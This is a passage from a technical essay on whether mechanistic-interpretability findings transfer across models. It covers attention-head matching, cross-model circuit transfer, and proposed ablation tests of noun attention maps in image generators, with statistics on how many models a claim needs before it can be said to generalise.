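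Trott treats a functional match as the minimum and the other kinds of match as extra support. A developmental match concerns training, not denoising steps, so testing for one requires copies of a model saved during training.

As a trial, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous word in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, with nine separately trained copies of each. In all four sizes, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Their location was much less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Layer numbers are therefore unreliable for finding corresponding heads, even between copies of one model. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the trial doesn't show that the heads did the same job.

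The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues imagine that a strong form of it would allow a "periodic table of visual features". If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has dealt with three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They list diffusion models among the alternatives that need more attention, and treat whether methods transfer and whether conclusions transfer as separate open questions.

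Universality may also hold in one respect and fail in another. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two language models on programming tasks and found that both had circuits for the same concepts, but at different depths and with different dynamics. With only two models, the study can't establish whether training data, architecture or random starting weights caused these differences.

Evidence is mixed on whether attention heads with similar roles occupy similar positions in different models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads affecting many tasks were in similar places, usually the first or second layer, in all the Llama models and two Qwen models it tested. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found such heads concentrated in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small but found no such concentration in Pythia-160M, though noisier measurements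 may explain part of the difference. Even where positions agree, these heads support language processing in general, and the positions of heads for a specific concept, such as copper or Van Gogh, might be less consistent.

### Similar representations, different causes

Two models can hold much the same information and use it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers.

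A classifier trained on one model could also predict whether another would answer correctly, with 66 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Removing the information behind these predictions changed only 1.5 per cent of answers in one test and 5.5 per cent in a larger one. The 1.5 per cent figure comes from only five problems, those that all 14 models in the main group solved.

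Usama and Chang also switched off individual heads. Switching off the most influential head changed 63 per cent of answers in one model, but 20 per cent in two others. This suggests that the models distribute their computation differently, although switching off a whole head can disrupt much more than reasoning.

One of their controls is directly useful for image models. Untrained networks with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained networks were (0.612). Much of the similarity therefore came from the architecture rather than training. Anyone who finds similar attention patterns in two image generators should check whether untrained copies have them too.

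*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) offers a clearer warning about attention heads. Xu found heads in three language models by what they attended to, then replaced their outputs with averages. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Where Xu reports it, the average change for ten random sets of heads from the same layers is in brackets.

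| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the correct name, "Mary" | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Attend to the repeated name, "John" | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

All three models have heads that attend to the correct name, but each model depends most on a different type of head. The most selective of these heads, in Pythia, attends about 20 times as much to the correct name as to the other one, yet removing it and the next four did no harm. Li, Wang and colleagues found the same thing in Wan2.1, where some heads' maps followed a moving basketball but removing those heads did not change its path.

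Xu's procedure therefore transferred between models, but the circuit did not. The study covers only three models, which differ in several ways at once. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small can't do this task, but other researchers first mapped the task's circuit in that model, so Xu's prompts or scoring may differ from theirs.

### Can one model's circuit predict another's?

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, report more hopeful results. They don't expect components to match one to one. Instead, they learn a mapping from a small language model to a larger one:

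$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W$$

Here s_small lists how important each head and MLP in the small model is for a task, and W is the learned mapping. Training W involves running the large model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one. Components with high predicted scores keep their activations from the normal prompt, while the activations of the rest are shifted towards those from the corrupted prompt. The training objective is to keep the large model's output close to normal while preserving few components.

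The mapping can work on a task it was not trained on. In the main test, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, it beat four controls: an untrained mapping, shuffled importance scores, a shuffled mapping, and a rule that matched layers by relative depth. The depth rule did no better than an untrained mapping. So knowing that Stable Diffusion 1.5 controls objects 38 per cent of the way through its cross-attention layers may not help much in finding the equivalent layers in other models.

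Success depended heavily on how closely the models were related. The table gives scores for a multiple-choice task, and a higher score means the chosen components better preserve the model's behaviour. Shao and colleagues report the predicted score as a percentage of the score from analysing the large model directly. That percentage includes what a random mapping achieves, so the last column counts only the improvement over random.

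| Models | Random mapping | Predicted from small model | Direct analysis | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
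| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The full recovery in the top row is partly due to a weak baseline, because direct analysis worked poorly in the 3B model. Each predicted score is also the best result from up to three ways of training the mapping. Still, some information about circuits clearly carries over between closely related models. The closest parallel in image generation would be a transfer from FLUX.1[schnell] to FLUX.1[dev]. Going from a U-Net to an MM-DiT would be a much larger step than any in this table.

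### A prediction about noun maps

Some researchers already assume, for newer models, a version of the claim that a noun's attention map marks the region the noun controls. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), for example, states that the image-to-text part of joint attention "functions equivalently" to cross-attention. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) uses attention from the image to important words to choose promising random seeds, first in Stable Diffusion and then in diffusion transformers. This shows that the method transfers, but not that those words control the same regions in both kinds of model.

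A high mIoU wouldn't be enough either, since it shows only that the map and the object overlap closely. Claims in this field often go further than their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

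A useful test starts with a prediction that could fail. For instance, researchers might predict that removing a tenth of a noun's attention contribution from inside its mapped region will spoil the object at least 20 percentage points more often than removing a tenth from outside it. Before running the test, they would publish the prediction, the nouns, the number of seeds and the rule for drawing the region. A pilot on other models could set the amounts.

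Researchers making such a claim should also state their assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that papers making causal claims often report a good validation score instead of the assumptions behind the claim. One assumption here is that other words don't compensate when the noun's contribution disappears. The hospital bed in Kong and colleagues' study stayed in the picture without the word "bed", so this assumption can fail.

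### Measuring the same thing in every model

The test has five steps:

1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "a dog on a beach", and record how much "dog" contributes to each image position.
2. Draw the region from the attention map for "dog", using the rule fixed in advance.
3. Run the model again from the same noise, removing a tenth of the total contribution from positions inside the region.
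4. Do the same for positions outside the region.
5. Compare the pictures.

Suppose "dog" contributes 100 units across 1,024 patches, with 70 units going to the 200 patches inside its region and 30 to the other 824. Removing 10 units means removing the word's contribution from about 29 patches inside the region or 275 outside it. Spreading the change over more patches could make it less harmful, so a further comparison should remove the contribution from equal numbers of patches inside and outside the region.

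The removal has to mean the same thing in each design:

| Design | Where to remove the noun's contribution | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net or DiT with cross-attention | Cross-attention layers | The text encoder may already have mixed the noun with other words |
| MM-DiT | The part of joint attention where patches attend to text | The noun also influences the image through padding and other words |
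| Autoregressive generator | Attention from image positions to the prompt | An early change affects every later token |

For autoregressive models, researchers could hold the earlier tokens fixed and measure how the prediction for the next token changes. But the same intervention can mean different things in different models. Li and colleagues studied attention sinks by applying the same kinds of intervention to FLUX.1 and Infinity, but Infinity's main sink was also its first draft of the image.

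*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that could reduce the mixing in the encoder. It replaces each word's vector with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it appears in the same position. The new vector for "dog" contains the word's meaning and its place in the prompt, but nothing about the beach. With these vectors, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1[schnell] and FLUX.2 Klein followed complex prompts about as well as before, according to comparisons made by a vision-language model.

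Running the noun test with both ordinary vectors and vectors that carry no context from the encoder would show whether that context affects the result. The ordinary vectors are still needed because a model that can work without context may still use it when it is available.

### Why random controls aren't enough

Any removal does some damage, so the test needs more than one random removal of the same size for comparison. In Xu's experiments, a single random set of heads happened to raise OLMo's accuracy by 5 points, which made the effect of removing the heads that attend to the repeated name look infinitely greater than chance. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, and removing the heads that attend to the name lowered it about five times as much. On another task, removing the selected heads from OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the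 same layer lowered it by 58, so almost any damage to that layer would have looked impressive without the control.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows that a circuit can beat random controls without being specific to its task. The study found circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing a circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing the circuits for other tasks. With another method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points.

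The noun test therefore needs a comparison with other tokens. Researchers could remove an equal contribution of "beach" from the dog's region, or of a padding token whose map covers the dog. If this degrades the image of the dog just as much, the region is sensitive to disturbance in general, and the result provides little evidence about the word "dog".

Li and Subramani also found that the choice of method can affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task. On a scale where 1 means identical, two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If researchers study Stable Diffusion with prompt swaps and FLUX with attention contributions, they could easily mistake differences between the methods for differences between the models.

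A credible claim also needs several measures of the outcome. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 but hardly affected accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. For pictures, an object detector can check whether a dog is present, people who don't know which change produced the picture can judge whether the dog still looks like one, and LPIPS can measure how much the rest of the picture has changed.

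Using the same seed makes runs of one model comparable, but it doesn't make Stable Diffusion comparable with FLUX.1, because their latents differ in shape. Comparisons between models therefore have to use averages over many prompts. One image from each of ten prompts is also more informative than ten images from one prompt.

### Matching heads by effect

In a stricter version of the test, researchers would check whether equivalent heads link "dog" to its region in each model. To find equivalent heads, they first need to know how much heads vary between copies of a single model.

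Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models repeatedly from different random starting weights, with 50 copies of most designs. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another for the head with the most similar attention. In symbols, the match for head i is

$$s_i = \max_j \; \overline{\cos}\left(A_i, A_j\right)$$

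where A is a head's matrix of attention weights and the bar denotes an average over prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average match was 1.0 in the first layer and only about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and longer prompts lowered the scores further. A common change to the training method, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads substantially more consistent.

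These are language models, but the middle layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also control styles and objects. This makes it more plausible that retraining alone could explain why the layers that control objects and facts shift slightly between versions 1.5 and 2.1.

Similar attention doesn't establish that two heads are equivalent, as Xu's heads show. For image models, it would be better to match heads by their effects. Researchers could weaken each head, measure how much this changes each of perhaps 30 concepts, and pair the heads whose effects are most alike.

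Searching for the best match also makes a false match more likely as the number of heads grows. Suppose an unrelated head has a one in a thousand chance of looking like a good match. The chance of at least one false match is 12 per cent among the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 75 per cent among the 1,368 heads of FLUX.1-dev. Researchers can guard against this by choosing pairs of heads with one set of prompts and testing them with another.

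### Choosing the models

To find out why a result changed, researchers need models that differ in only one factor, such as those Wang, Fan and Pan trained with different text encoders. To test joint attention, they would train one model with cross-attention and one with joint attention, using the same encoder, captions and number of parameters. They would need at least two separately trained copies of each. Esser and colleagues compared designs in much this way, but their aim was to measure performance.

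Researchers should hold out at least one architecture until the end of the study. They might develop their procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1, fix every setting, and only then run it on Infinity. The procedure must include a rule for choosing layers, since a list of layer numbers would not carry over to a new model. If they have to adjust the rule to make it work on Infinity, Infinity has become part of the development set and they need another model for the final test.

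Published results should include failures. Readers know that LocoGen's locations for style don't generalise to every U-Net only because the LocoGen paper reported what went wrong in DeepFloyd. Xu's five labels are a convenient format for reporting each result: primary cause, secondary cause, correlate, interferer and null. For example, an attention head whose map clearly outlines a dog but which has no effect on the generated dog would be a correlate.

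### What would count for and against the claim

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Removing "dog" inside its region does clearly more damage in every model, including the one held back | The finding transfers to these designs |
| This happens with cross-attention but not in a matched model with joint attention | The finding depends on how text enters the image |
| The map covers the dog, but removal inside does no more damage than removal outside | The map locates the dog without showing what the word controls |
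| Removing "beach" from the dog's region does just as much damage | The effect isn't specific to the noun |
| The result holds for some nouns and not others | The claim needs a narrower wording |

Even the most favourable result would show only that the finding transfers, not that the models share a mechanism. Two models could both pass the test even if the word "dog" acts on the image patches directly in one and partly through padding tokens in the other.

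To compare mechanisms, researchers could measure how much of a word's total effect reaches the image patches directly through attention. They would compare the effect of blocking the patches' attention to "dog" with the effect of replacing "dog" with a neutral word at the text encoder's output. If the direct route accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect in Stable Diffusion and 30 per cent in FLUX.1, the mechanisms would differ even if their attention maps looked similar.

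### How many models are enough?

Suppose that a share p of all image generators show some finding. The chance that n independently chosen models all show it is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with n successes out of n, known as the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models tested, all successful | Lower bound on the share of models |
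|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A finding that held in all three models tested, as in the study of layers that control written words, could therefore still fail in most models. A single failure among ten models lowers the bound from 74 to 61 per cent.

Even these figures are too high, because the models aren't independent. According to Spingarn and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use T5-XXL and the same version of CLIP as text encoders. Many generators probably also share training pictures. If ten models belonged to four families whose members always gave the same result, they would count as four, and the bound would be 47 per cent. *DifFRACT*'s colour result held in three models, but two of them are versions of FLUX.1, so the appropriate bound is closer to 22 per cent than to 37.

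There is also no good list of models to sample from. Trott points out that existing models reflect particular research and commercial interests and don't represent all possible models. A percentage of "all image generators" is therefore hard to interpret. It is more useful to find out which design choices a result depends on, and a few carefully matched models can show this better than a long list of released ones.

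Outsiders can't run either kind of study on closed commercial generators, so results from open models are only predictions about those systems until their developers test them.
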